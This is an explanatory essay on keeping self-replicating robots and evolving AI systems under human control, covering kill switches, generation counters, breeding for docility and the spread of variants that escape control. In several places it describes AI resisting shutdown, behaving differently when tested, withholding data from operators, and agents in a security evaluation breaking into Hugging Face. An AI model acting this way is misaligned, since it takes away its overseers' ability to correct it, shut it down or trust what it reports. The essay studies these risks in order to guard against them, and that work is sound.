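The Robot Baby Project in Amsterdam came closer to a breeding population in 2016. Its robots shared one environment, and their offspring joined them there after its "birth". The journalist Emil Rijcken credits Eiben as the first person to let two robots have a baby. These robots had no sensors, so little in their behaviour could be called docile or disobedient. *Real World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (2017) explains that the researchers used real robots because simulators lack physical plausibility and designs evolved in them may not carry over to real machines.

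The Autonomous Robot Evolution (ARE) project began in 2018 with a two-million-euro grant. Robohub's *Autonomous robot evolution* describes the Bristol team's plan for a birth clinic that would pick up ready-made "organs" for electronics, sensing and movement and print hot plastic around them. The team planned to demonstrate the complete system in a mock nuclear environment. By 2019, ARE had a system for building robots with sensors from genotypes without manual work.

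Progress towards a full evolving population was slower. Open Access Government's *Robot evolution* (2022) describes the Amsterdam group as still working on the first EvoSphere prototype that December. Nitschke and Eiben judged that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. A year earlier, Eiben and his co-authors had expected the first robots that could do so, at least semi-autonomously, to appear within a decade.

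For now, these robots have to depend on a centre because they cannot make their own motors or chips. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) distinguishes between assembling a copy from ready-made modules, which robots could already do, and making the modules themselves, which remained unsolved. Ellery's group is working to remove this barrier for robots on the Moon, and by 2022 it had printed electric motors but not yet the active electronics.

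The ready-made organs also let operators protect one part of docility. The clinic could fit every robot with a receiver that cuts the power on command, whatever the robot's genotype specifies. Because robots would not inherit this off switch, evolution could not remove it. But following orders and accepting correction would still depend on the controller, which evolves.

### The price of central production

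Emma Hart, a computer scientist on the ARE project, told ZME Science (2022) that a central system with a human overseer and a kill switch was "the most obvious and effective solution". Ellery and Eiben list central production among their safeguards for the Moon but judge it impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

The table compares lunar replicators that each build two offspring per generation with a centre that builds two robots in the same time.

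| Generation | Self-replicating machines | Machines with one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 243 | 11 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 21 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 27 |

Ellery and Eiben give a total of about two million machines for thirteen generations, although their formula, which counts some machines more than once, gives 2.4 million. With either total, a centre would have to build more than 120,000 robots per generation to keep up. Engineers could build a centre that large on Earth, but on the Moon they would have to launch it or have machines build it, and replicators were meant to avoid that expense.

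Hart's advice doesn't really conflict with Ellery and Eiben's verdict, because the number of robots needed depends on the job. Cleaning up a nuclear site might take a few dozen, which a birth clinic could supply, while industrialising the Moon might take a million.

Central production gives people control only if people run the production centre. *AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) proposes a factory for places such as asteroids and the deep sea that would design, build and recycle robots for years without human intervention. People would set the overall mission, and the factory would use the robots' sensor data to choose new tasks and shape the fitness function. All reproduction would be central, but nobody would be there to notice if the robots became less docile. Whether new robots inherited docility would depend on the software running the factory rather than on the existing robots.

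### Broadcasting the instructions

Operators can let machines multiply exponentially without giving them the full instructions for replication. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer transmits each construction step to many simple machines, which carry it out without storing the plan. In von Neumann's terms, the machines have no tape, so they contain no instructions that could be copied or mutate. NASA's 1980 study had already suggested that workers on Earth could control a lunar factory this way, supplying the information for replication from outside.

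Freitas and Merkle adopt the broadcast architecture for their proposed molecular assembler. It makes the replicating part smaller and simpler and lets operators quickly switch the assembler to building something new. They also call the architecture "inherently safe" because the individual machines cannot function on their own.

Broadcasting makes correction much easier than exact copying does, because the operators can change the broadcast and every machine then builds to the new plan. However, a mistake in the broadcast also reaches every machine at once, and a broken transmitter stops them all. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that local control is more robust, more adaptable and easier to scale, but they prefer a single source of control for safety.

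They compare the arrangement to a living cell, whose nucleus holds the DNA and sends instructions to as many as ten million protein-building structures called ribosomes. Ribosomes will also build from a virus's instructions, and a machine that follows broadcasts might likewise follow anyone who can imitate the transmitter. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend encrypting a device's instructions. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought this was their most interesting idea and wondered whether cells had evolved encryption against viruses.

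A machine with enough memory could also record the broadcast and play it back later. It would then have a tape, and its descendants could evolve. The safety of the scheme therefore depends on the machines staying simple. This seems achievable for a molecular assembler, which needs only a small set of commands. It would be much harder for a lunar factory, which needs a lot of memory to find ore and repair itself.

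Distance also limits control over reproduction. A radio signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon but years to reach another star, so nobody on Earth could direct the construction of a probe there step by step.

### Withholding an ingredient

Machines can also carry their own instructions and build their own offspring, but depend on people for a material they need to do so. The Foresight guidelines suggest using artificial "vitamins" not found in any natural environment. Freitas and Merkle believe that vitamins and broadcast instructions make replication almost impossible outside a highly artificial setting.

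Ellery and Eiben apply the idea to the Moon by restricting two supplies. The first is common salt, which operators would have to ship from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. The factory would need salt to make motor magnets, silicone plastics, glass and light sensors, and to replenish the electrolyte it uses to extract metals. The second is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material, which the machines would get from a central source at the lunar south pole. Without these, they could not make tool steel, motors or the cathodes of their vacuum tubes.

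Cutting off the salt would stop reproduction quickly because the population grows quickly. Suppose some disobedient machines have hoarded enough salt to multiply a hundredfold. If they triple every generation, they will use it up in a little over four generations. Existing machines might continue to operate and repair themselves for some time after that, because Ellery and Eiben's chemistry recycles some of the salt.

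Salt looks like the more dependable of the two supplies to restrict, because it is naturally scarce on the Moon. The metals are present there, and a machine that can mine other ores might be able to mine them too, unless something guards the site. A machine could also escape either restriction if its chemistry changed so that it no longer needed the ingredient, and a shortage would favour machines with that change.

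A general embargo stops both docile and disobedient machines from reproducing. Operators could avoid this by supplying only machines that pass an inspection, which would restore some of the screening that a birth clinic provides. But they would have to inspect hundreds of thousands of machines in each of the final generations. Ellery and Eiben already warn that the supply hubs would become traffic bottlenecks as the population grows.

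Shipping the salt would also become a burden. If each new machine needed a kilogram, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1.6 million machines would need 1,600 tonnes, two thirds of it for the last generation. The dependence therefore reduces the growth that Ellery and Eiben wanted to keep.

The scheme also has to suit the place where it is used. Ellery and Eiben note that salt would not work as a kill switch on Mars, and Ellery later added that neither supply could restrain an interstellar probe.

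### Limiting the number of generations

Ellery proposes a counter for machines that a supply ship cannot reach. Unlike the other controls, it is inside the machine. It is modelled on telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes, which get shorter each time a cell divides. A human cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions.

The machine's memory has a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted generation. Before reproducing, the machine physically removes a cell from its own tail. It then builds a blank memory for the offspring, with a tail of the reduced length, and copies the instructions into that memory. When no cells remain in the tail, reproduction ends. Ellery prefers physical removal to changing a stored number because he thinks it is more robust.

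In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery described a simpler version in which the copier skips the first cell each time, which alone would shorten only the offspring's tail. Unlike a biological cell that divides, a parent machine survives as a separate individual, so it could keep its original tail and go on building offspring. His own design therefore shortens the parent's tail too.

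A cap of thirteen generations limits how far docility can drift, because no machine is more than thirteen copying steps from the founder. If each step has a 0.999 chance of preserving docility, a machine in the thirteenth generation has a 98.7 per cent chance of being docile, compared with 37 per cent after a thousand steps. The cap also limits how many descendants a disobedient machine can have if its counter still works. A disobedient machine and its descendants can number at most 27 if it appears in the tenth generation, but 531,441, a third of the final population, if it appears in the first. The early generations therefore deserve the closest inspection, and are also the easiest to inspect because they contain so few machines.

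The design's weak point is that the tail counts only generations, so a machine that builds two offspring per generation needs a second counter, such as a toggle switch. Ellery warns that if this counter fails, replication could become uncontrolled, like a cancer. The machine could build a third offspring, a fourth and so on, all with the same tail length. Each offspring's line would still end on schedule, but nothing would limit the number of lines.

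As a last resort, Ellery proposes storing a computer virus in the machine's memory, to be triggered if the machine tries to build a third offspring. The virus would overwrite the weights of the machine's neural circuits. Setting the weights to zero would disconnect the circuits, but tiny metal whiskers can grow across the gaps, so he suggests weights that make a network output its own weights and do little else. However, the trigger depends on counting offspring, so the fault that makes the virus necessary might also prevent it from running.

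Allowing only one offspring per generation would avoid the second counter. Ellery regards this version as reliable but slower, since it takes 20 or 21 generations to reach the same population. However, it is faster if a machine has to build its offspring one after the other. Thirteen generations of two offspring then take as long as 26 builds, while the single-offspring version takes about 21, because each new machine starts reproducing sooner. The drawback is a longer chain of copies, with more steps at which docility can be lost.

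Cancer gives reason for caution about any such counter. Between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most of the rest lengthen them by copying from one telomere to another. A machine that can manufacture memory cells could in principle add some to its own tail. Ellery points out that cells replicate by default because they evolved that way, and that a designed machine will not. That should make a breakdown less likely at first, but it gives no protection once a variant without a working counter exists. He concludes that designers need several layers of safeguards.

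The Foresight guidelines suggest programming a termination date into each device. Unlike a generation counter, a termination date would also stop machines that no longer reproduce but still operate. However, every machine would need a reliable clock, and obedient machines would be shut down too.

### Silent robots and likeable robots

Eiben and his co-authors call reproduction outside the centre the "Jurassic Park scenario", after the story in which cloned dinosaurs breed despite their makers' precautions. They consider it very unlikely but conceivable, and suggest a controlled ingredient as a second barrier.

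Eiben and colleagues think it more realistic that robots will stop sharing their operational data. Even without any plan to deceive, a robot that transmits less might save power, do its job better and so have more offspring, until the operators know little about most of the population. Their partial remedy is a mandatory data recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Operators could also refuse to breed from any robot with gaps in its record, so that withholding data no longer helps a robot reproduce.

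Their other worry concerns the operators. People become fond of robots, and evolution could favour big eyes, appealing movements or "lovely" sounds. An operator might give a charming robot extra energy, let it reproduce when it should not, or hesitate to use the kill switch. This could happen without the robots understanding any of it, as long as some are more likeable than others and people treat those better. This objection is harder to answer than the technical ones because the human overseer helps select for the wrong trait. It would help to fix the breeding criteria in advance and leave the decisions to people who see only the test results.

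There may also be a moral objection to the kill switch. Eiben and colleagues point out that people may come to see robots that reproduce and evolve as a form of life. Shutting down their evolution might then seem like killing a living being, and people might accept tighter limits on how they control the robots.

### Software that anyone can copy

Central control is much harder to maintain over software. A language model's weights are stored in files that are easy to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Training a large model requires a data centre, so the first copy does come from a central facility, similar to a birth clinic. But once a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone with suitable computers can make more copies, retrain them and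 pass them on. If the developer deletes its own copy, the others remain. Screening before release is also much less useful, because a user can train the docility out of a model that passed every test.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers, and only lets users send requests, has most of the powers of a reproduction centre. It can count the running copies, test each new version and withdraw one that misbehaves. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent of lunar salt, since every running copy needs them. But chips run all kinds of software, so a supplier has to know what a customer intends to run to decide whether to withhold them.

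Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose controls that would extend beyond the model itself. Their letter in the journal *PNAS* responds to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios they find useful but difficult to govern without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model for five properties:

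- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or added weights persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting itself, further training or merging with other models
- whether rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion of controls favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to an environment, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

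The first four closely match the biological conditions for natural selection. To show why the assessment is urgent, Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an AI agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. These changes can persist even if the weights stay the same, so checking only the weights would miss them.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. These would cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, reward models, merged models, deployment settings and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. If a model resisted shutdown, its developer could use the records to find every system derived from it. The Foresight guidelines had already recommended audit trails for physical replicators.

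Releasing an agent would then depend on explicit conditions. The agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, and an independent log must record its high-risk actions. Each variant must carry a digital signature that its issuer can revoke. The developer must also run shutdown tests, specified in advance, in conditions unlike those of training. These tests verify that the agent is corrigible, meaning that it does not resist correction, modification or shutdown. They correspond to the screening of newborn robots.

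Although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, most of their conditions are prohibitions or requirements without numbers. They do not say how many of the five properties a system must have before the controls apply, or how often it may fail a shutdown test. They present no data on whether the scheme works. Still, a developer could apply several of the conditions now, and an outright ban on agents buying their own computing power is easier to enforce than a limit on a numerical score for evolvability.

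The scheme is weakest for models whose weights are already public. Revoking a signature stops a variant only on computers whose owners check signatures, and a person who retrains a downloaded model at home doesn't have to keep a lineage record. Regulators could require large cloud companies to check both, which would cover models too big to run anywhere else. People could still run smaller models outside the system, and more capable ones as ordinary hardware improved.

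## Selecting for docility in each generation

Operators who control reproduction can use it to breed for docility, much as farmers breed cows for milk, as well as to stop disobedient machines. They let the machines vary, measure how docile each one is, and let only the most docile reproduce. They don't need to know which instructions make a machine docile. Unlike error correction, breeding can raise docility above the founder's level, but it requires inherited variation, which exact copying removes.

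### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the chosen parents' average score minus the whole population's average. The response R is the offspring's average score minus that same population average. The heritability h² is the share of variation in the trait that parents reliably pass to their offspring.

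Suppose a population of robots averages 60 points on a docility test, and the operators breed only from a group that averages 80, so the selection differential, S, is 20. The offspring will average 70 if heritability is 0.5, but only 62 if it is 0.1, because then most of the parents' advantage came from things they could not pass on, such as an easy test or a patient operator.

Breeders often express S in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of scores in a population, and call the result the selection intensity, i. If the scores follow a bell curve, breeding from the best 20 per cent gives an i of 1.40, and breeding from the best 5 per cent gives 2.06. Choosing a quarter as many parents therefore speeds up progress by less than 50 per cent.

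A developer of language models could estimate how heritable docility is by picking the most docile variants of a model, deriving successors from them, and dividing R by S. S is the average docility of the selected variants minus the average of all the original variants, and R is the average docility of the successors minus that same average.

### The farm foxes

The best-known attempt to breed animals for docility alone began in Novosibirsk in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to tame the silver fox, a colour variant of the red fox. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019, *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*). He tested foxes by putting a hand into the cage. The breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals and then selected for friendliness, according to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing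 (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*.

*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only foxes that responded to the experimenter with friendly behaviour, such as whining and tail-wagging, could breed. These were about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females in each generation. *Human Social Evolution* gives a single figure of about 10 per cent.

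Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, published the results in *American Scientist* in 1999. The "elite" foxes, which sought human contact as dogs do, made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

The elite share rose from 18 to 35 per cent in ten generations, which is impressive but slower than the breeder's equation suggests. If friendliness follows a bell curve of constant width, that rise means average friendliness increased by about half a standard deviation. With 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females breeding, the selection intensity averages 1.73, so even a modest heritability of 0.3 should produce an increase of that size in each generation.

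The foxes' progress probably slowed in part because the scale had a maximum score. Once many foxes earn that score, the breeders cannot tell which of them is tamest, so the selection differential, S, shrinks even though few animals breed. A docility test for machines would run into the same limit as the machines improved. Crosses with foxes from other farms may also have slowed progress. *Geometric morphometric investigation* reports that these were made periodically to limit inbreeding, although *Genotyping-By-Sequencing* calls the tame population a closed line.

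The foxes seem to inherit their tameness. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a study in which Harri and colleagues compared ordinary Finnish farm foxes with the offspring of foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The foxes from the tame line were more willing to take food from a person's hand and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Hybrids fell in between, as expected if the difference is inherited. The groups were small, with at most 19 foxes in each.

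Lord and colleagues dispute the usual story that Belyaev turned wild foxes into tame ones in ten generations. Breeders on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had kept silver foxes since the 1880s, and in 1928 Leo Frank, a fur trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. Mitochondrial DNA from 24 foxes in the experiment was all of Canadian origin. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows Frank holding one. Lord and colleagues found no record of anyone deliberately breeding them for friendliness, though experts of the time thought docile foxes had more young. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, describes the founders as products of more than 50 generations of selection for docility, which looks like an overstatement.

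Trut disputes the criticism but concedes, in Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story we thought*, that under 10 per cent of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. That is enough for Lord and colleagues' explanation, because if a few founders already carry calm variants, selection can quickly make those variants common without new mutations. Belyaev had also favoured exceptionally calm animals as founders. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

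The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection can spread docility that some founders already have, but much weaker evidence that it can produce docility when no founder has it. This limitation matters less for machines than for otters, because engineers can start with a docile founder.

Belyaev also believed that selecting for tameness had changed the foxes' bodies, giving them floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. If he was right, anyone who selects machines for docility should expect side effects too. Lord and colleagues doubt that the selection caused these changes. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, but the trait already existed in foxes on Prince Edward Island, and both populations were small enough for the difference to arise by chance. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*,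 accept some of these points about the foxes but consider the criteria for a domestication trait too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait all domesticated animals share, and that they share it by definition.

Tameness is also narrower than docility. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* collects biologists' definitions of tame behaviour, which include less fear of humans, less aggression and weaker reactions to stress. None of these requires an animal to follow instructions or accept interruption. An operator who wants robots that accept shutdown would have to test them by shutting them down, preferably during a task.

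### Whether AI systems are already domesticated

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people already breed AI systems for docility. They were responding to a 2023 claim by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, inherit much of their temperament, and leave different numbers of offspring, yet people have made many breeds meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding.

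Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. Language models pass it easily. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. Developers will probably also weed out models that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, so such models will have fewer successors.

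Biologists disagree about whether human control should define domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, reject such definitions and note that Lord and colleagues do too, though the two groups propose different replacements. The argument about AI requires only that people choose which systems have successors and that they choose obedient ones, so it doesn't depend on the word "domestication".

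Hendrycks expects commercial competition to undermine that choice, as companies hand more decisions to whichever systems perform best. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where safety has improved alongside competition because passengers care about it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is a harder case. Engineers know how a reactor or an aircraft can fail, but an AI system can fail in many ways, and its makers often cannot explain its behaviour.

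Airline passengers hear about crashes, while the customers of an AI company mostly see whether a model does what they ask. If a model ignores instructions, they will notice and switch to another. They will rarely find out whether a model would resist correction or shutdown, because they have no occasion to try. So the market probably selects strongly for following instructions and hardly at all for the other parts of docility, which leaves those to developers and regulators.

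Boudry and Friederich caution that a domesticated system need not be safe. An army that bred AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely, as breeders controlled that of the American Bully XL, a dog that can be dangerous even to its owner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, because people decided which models to develop further. One reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, however, took the break-in to mean that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

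### Breeding for capability at the same time

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. In Boudry's summary of this part of *Evolvable AI*, breeders selected animals and crops for traits such as coat colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".

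Breeders have a way to calculate the damage. Selecting for one trait also changes a second trait if some of the same inherited differences affect both. The genetic correlation r measures this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. If r is negative for capability and docility, variants that make a system more capable tend to make it less docile. The change in docility per generation, in standard deviations, is then

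CR = i × h_C × h_D × r

where CR stands for correlated response, i is the intensity of selection for capability, and h_C and h_D are the square roots of the two heritabilities.

Suppose r is −0.3, both heritabilities are 0.49, and the top 20 per cent by capability reproduce. The square root of each heritability is 0.7, so CR is 1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × (−0.3), or about −0.21. Capability rises by 0.69 standard deviations per generation while docility falls by about 0.21, although nobody has selected against docility. If these values stayed constant for ten generations, docility would fall by about 2.1 standard deviations, leaving the average system less docile than 98 per cent of the founding population.

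The operators can cancel this loss by also selecting for docility. They need a direct response of 0.206 (the loss before rounding), which at a heritability of 0.49 requires a selection intensity of 0.206 / 0.49, or 0.42. Discarding the least docile quarter of the candidates before choosing the most capable fifth of the rest gives almost exactly this intensity. The calculation treats the two test scores as uncorrelated among the candidates, which makes little difference to the result. With this extra selection, the operators need a third more candidates to get the same number of parents, and capability rises by 0.62 standard deviations per generation instead of 0.69.

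The share of candidates that the operators must discard depends heavily on the docility test. If the test is so noisy that the heritability of its scores is only 0.1, the required selection intensity rises to 0.93, and the operators must discard nearly six candidates in ten. They cannot offset a decline in any aspect of docility that they have no test for.

Much of the dispute is about the value of r. Boudry's main reply to Müller and colleagues is, in effect, that r is close to zero. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a desire for dominance can only come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

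The chess example is weak because a correlated response requires inherited variation in both traits, and chess programs hardly vary in docility, since none of them can do anything about being switched off. Boudry and Friederich themselves describe a chess program's goal as narrow and note that the program has no idea what it is or how it came about. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. An agent that can write code and use a computer has ways of avoiding shutdown that a chess program lacks, so r could be zero for chess programs and well below zero for such agents.

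Boudry has better evidence in an article by Will Rinehart, who finds that successive models have scored higher on tests of alignment, roughly how well a system does what people intend. This counts against the idea that docility must decline as capability grows. It does not establish the value of r, though, because developers have also been selecting for good behaviour. That selection may have outweighed a negative correlation, in which case docility would start to fall if developers relaxed it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not give a value for r either, and their *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) refers only to a "trade-off between utility and controllability".

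One could estimate r by breeding a population of AI agents for capability alone and measuring their docility in every generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves, already carries out the breeding half of this experiment. Boudry cites it as a case of human control, because benchmarks that people chose largely determine which agents have offspring. Those benchmarks measure coding ability, so any change they caused in docility would be a correlated response.

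### What a clean test record proves

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues put more weight on the argument that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour (their phenotype). Behavioural tests are poor at finding rare but catastrophic failures.

Trials without a failure put only a loose upper limit on a system's failure rate. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). This drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such trials, the rate could still be close to 3 in 1,000.

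The table shows what this means for the 1.6 million lunar robots of Ellery's plan, if each one meets the tested situation once.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 1,000 trials | Expected failures among 1.6 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 160 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.6 |

A thousand trials will reliably remove the worst design but can barely distinguish the last two. In breeding, selection can act only on differences that the test reveals, so once most candidates pass, their remaining failure rates can drift from one generation to the next. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, those trials would occupy a single robot for nearly six years. Software is easier to test because testers can run thousands of copies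 at once. But each new generation is a different system, so its parent's clean record is evidence about it only to the extent that the two are alike.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Ten million tests in English provide little evidence about a failure that occurs only in Hungarian. If a system behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests.

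Müller and colleagues believe this is already happening, and *Evolvable AI* refers to "deceptive competence and persistence of hidden triggers" in existing models. Boudry notes that they cite no source for this. He regards much of the apparent deception as storytelling, in which a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues it. He adds that developers retrain models that behave this way, so deception currently lowers a model's chances of having successors.

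Boudry and Friederich consider a related worry, that a selfish system might work out what its breeders want and pretend to be docile. They reply that this worry presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For deception to evolve by natural selection, systems would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without their developers ever successfully selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

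This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't show that the breeding method works. Suppose one variant always accepts interruption and another accepts it only in situations resembling the test. Both pass, and neither needs to be selfish or to understand the test. If accepting interruption makes a system slightly less effective at its work, the second variant will look more capable, and breeders who select for both docility and capability will prefer it. Retraining may not prevent this, because it removes only the deception that developers detect.

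In *What Does AI Want?*, written after the July exchange, Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this is "not without risk", but he points out that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs without knowing anything about genes, and only recent techniques such as gene editing let them change the genotype directly. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but a breeder who misjudges a dog has only one bad dog, while a misjudged model may have millions of copies running by the end of the week. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties by reactivating a dormant gene, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

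Testers can improve their odds of finding failures by searching for them instead of sampling situations at random. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using evolutionary methods to breed a diverse collection of test scenarios that uncover rare but important failures. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary situations, a search that learns from near misses might find it in a few thousand attempts. But if the search finds nothing, testers have no equivalent of the 3/n rule for limiting how high the failure rate could be, because they don't know how likely the search was to succeed.

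### Many breeders with different aims

Müller and colleagues object that several breeders with different aims often shape an AI model, rather than the single developer assumed so far. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Where developers publish a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can all modify it and decide which versions spread. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

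Boudry argues that the selection of AI systems looks exactly like husbandry. Countless people produced medieval crops and dog breeds by making their own choices, often without thinking about it. Breeders with different tastes also select for different traits, and he thinks similar variety in the selection of AI systems makes it less likely that they will all end up selfish. He agrees that criminals and platforms may do harm, but he attributes that harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution, as with addictive cigarettes.

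A variety of breeders probably helps if the aim is for most systems to be docile, but it makes things worse if every system must be. Suppose 1,000 groups adapt a published model and 1 per cent of them prefer versions that ignore correction. The other 990 groups do not prevent those ten lineages from existing. It makes little difference to an official trying to shut down one of the ten whether its stubbornness came from human choice or natural selection.

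The breeders' lineages may not stay separate, either. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers freely borrow from one another, so a trait can pass between lineages as well as down them. They take this as a reason to think that AI development is less Darwinian than animal evolution. A technique for making a model ignore its safeguards could therefore spread to models whose breeders had selected for docility, although a technique for making models safer could spread just as fast.

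Müller and colleagues recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the announcement of their paper by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry would not go that far, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

They differ more about how much to give up for safety. The July reply argues from the precautionary principle that when experts think society could collapse, policy should address the worst outcomes they consider possible. Boudry responds that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames it for needless deaths from the rejection of nuclear power. He is more sympathetic to a narrower version, associated with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Selecting for docility need not wait for them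 to agree, because it can be done while sacrificing fairly little capability. In the worked example, with a good test, it slowed the growth of capability by about 9 per cent.

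## When selection favours variants that escape control

Accepting control usually slows a machine down. A robot that stops work whenever an operator calls, or waits for an inspection before it builds, will tend to have fewer offspring than one that does neither. If robots inherit this difference, the less docile ones will make up a growing share of each generation, even if they began as a single faulty copy. Making the founder more docile doesn't solve this, because the competition takes place among its descendants.

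### How a rare variant spreads

Suppose non-docile machines leave w times as many offspring as docile ones, and let p be their share of the population. The ratio of non-docile to docile machines, p / (1 − p), then grows by a factor of w in every generation. After t generations,

pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = wᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

If a variant that escapes control starts at one in a million and leaves w times as many offspring per generation as its competitors, it makes up half the population after about ln(1,000,000) / ln(w) generations. With a 10 per cent advantage, w is 1.1 and this takes 13.8 / 0.0953, or about 145 generations. With twice as many offspring, it takes about 20.

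| Advantage of the variant | Generations to reach 1 in 1,000 | Generations to reach half | Generations to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 | 2,083 |
| 10% | 72 | 145 | 217 |
| 50% | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Twice the offspring | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The variant stays below one in a thousand machines for the first half of the time it takes to spread to half the population. An operator who inspects 100 machines at the end of that period has about a one-in-ten chance of finding a non-docile one.

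Ellery's cap of thirteen generations would prevent most of this. A variant that starts at one in a million would reach only about 3 in a million by the last generation if it left 10 per cent more offspring than the others, and 0.8 per cent if it left twice as many.

A new variant can also die out by chance while it is rare. Suppose the population stays constant in size and the number of offspring varies at random, following a Poisson distribution. A single machine with a variant that raises its average number of offspring by 10 per cent then has about an 18 per cent chance of founding a lasting line, so the same mutation would have to arise five or six times, on average, before it took hold. If the variant doubles the average number of offspring, the chance is about 80 per cent.

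If the population can grow freely, the number of docile machines still rises even as their share of the population falls. Once salt, ore or computer memory runs short, non-docile machines start to replace them.

Operators can stop the spread without catching every non-docile machine. If they remove a share d of these machines before they reproduce, the variant's growth relative to docile machines falls from w to w(1 − d), and the variant dies out if the result is below 1. Removing just over 9 per cent in each generation is enough for a variant with a 10 per cent advantage, and just over half is enough for one with twice the offspring. These targets are undemanding, but they assume that non-docile machines don't become harder to catch.

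### Screens that select for evasion

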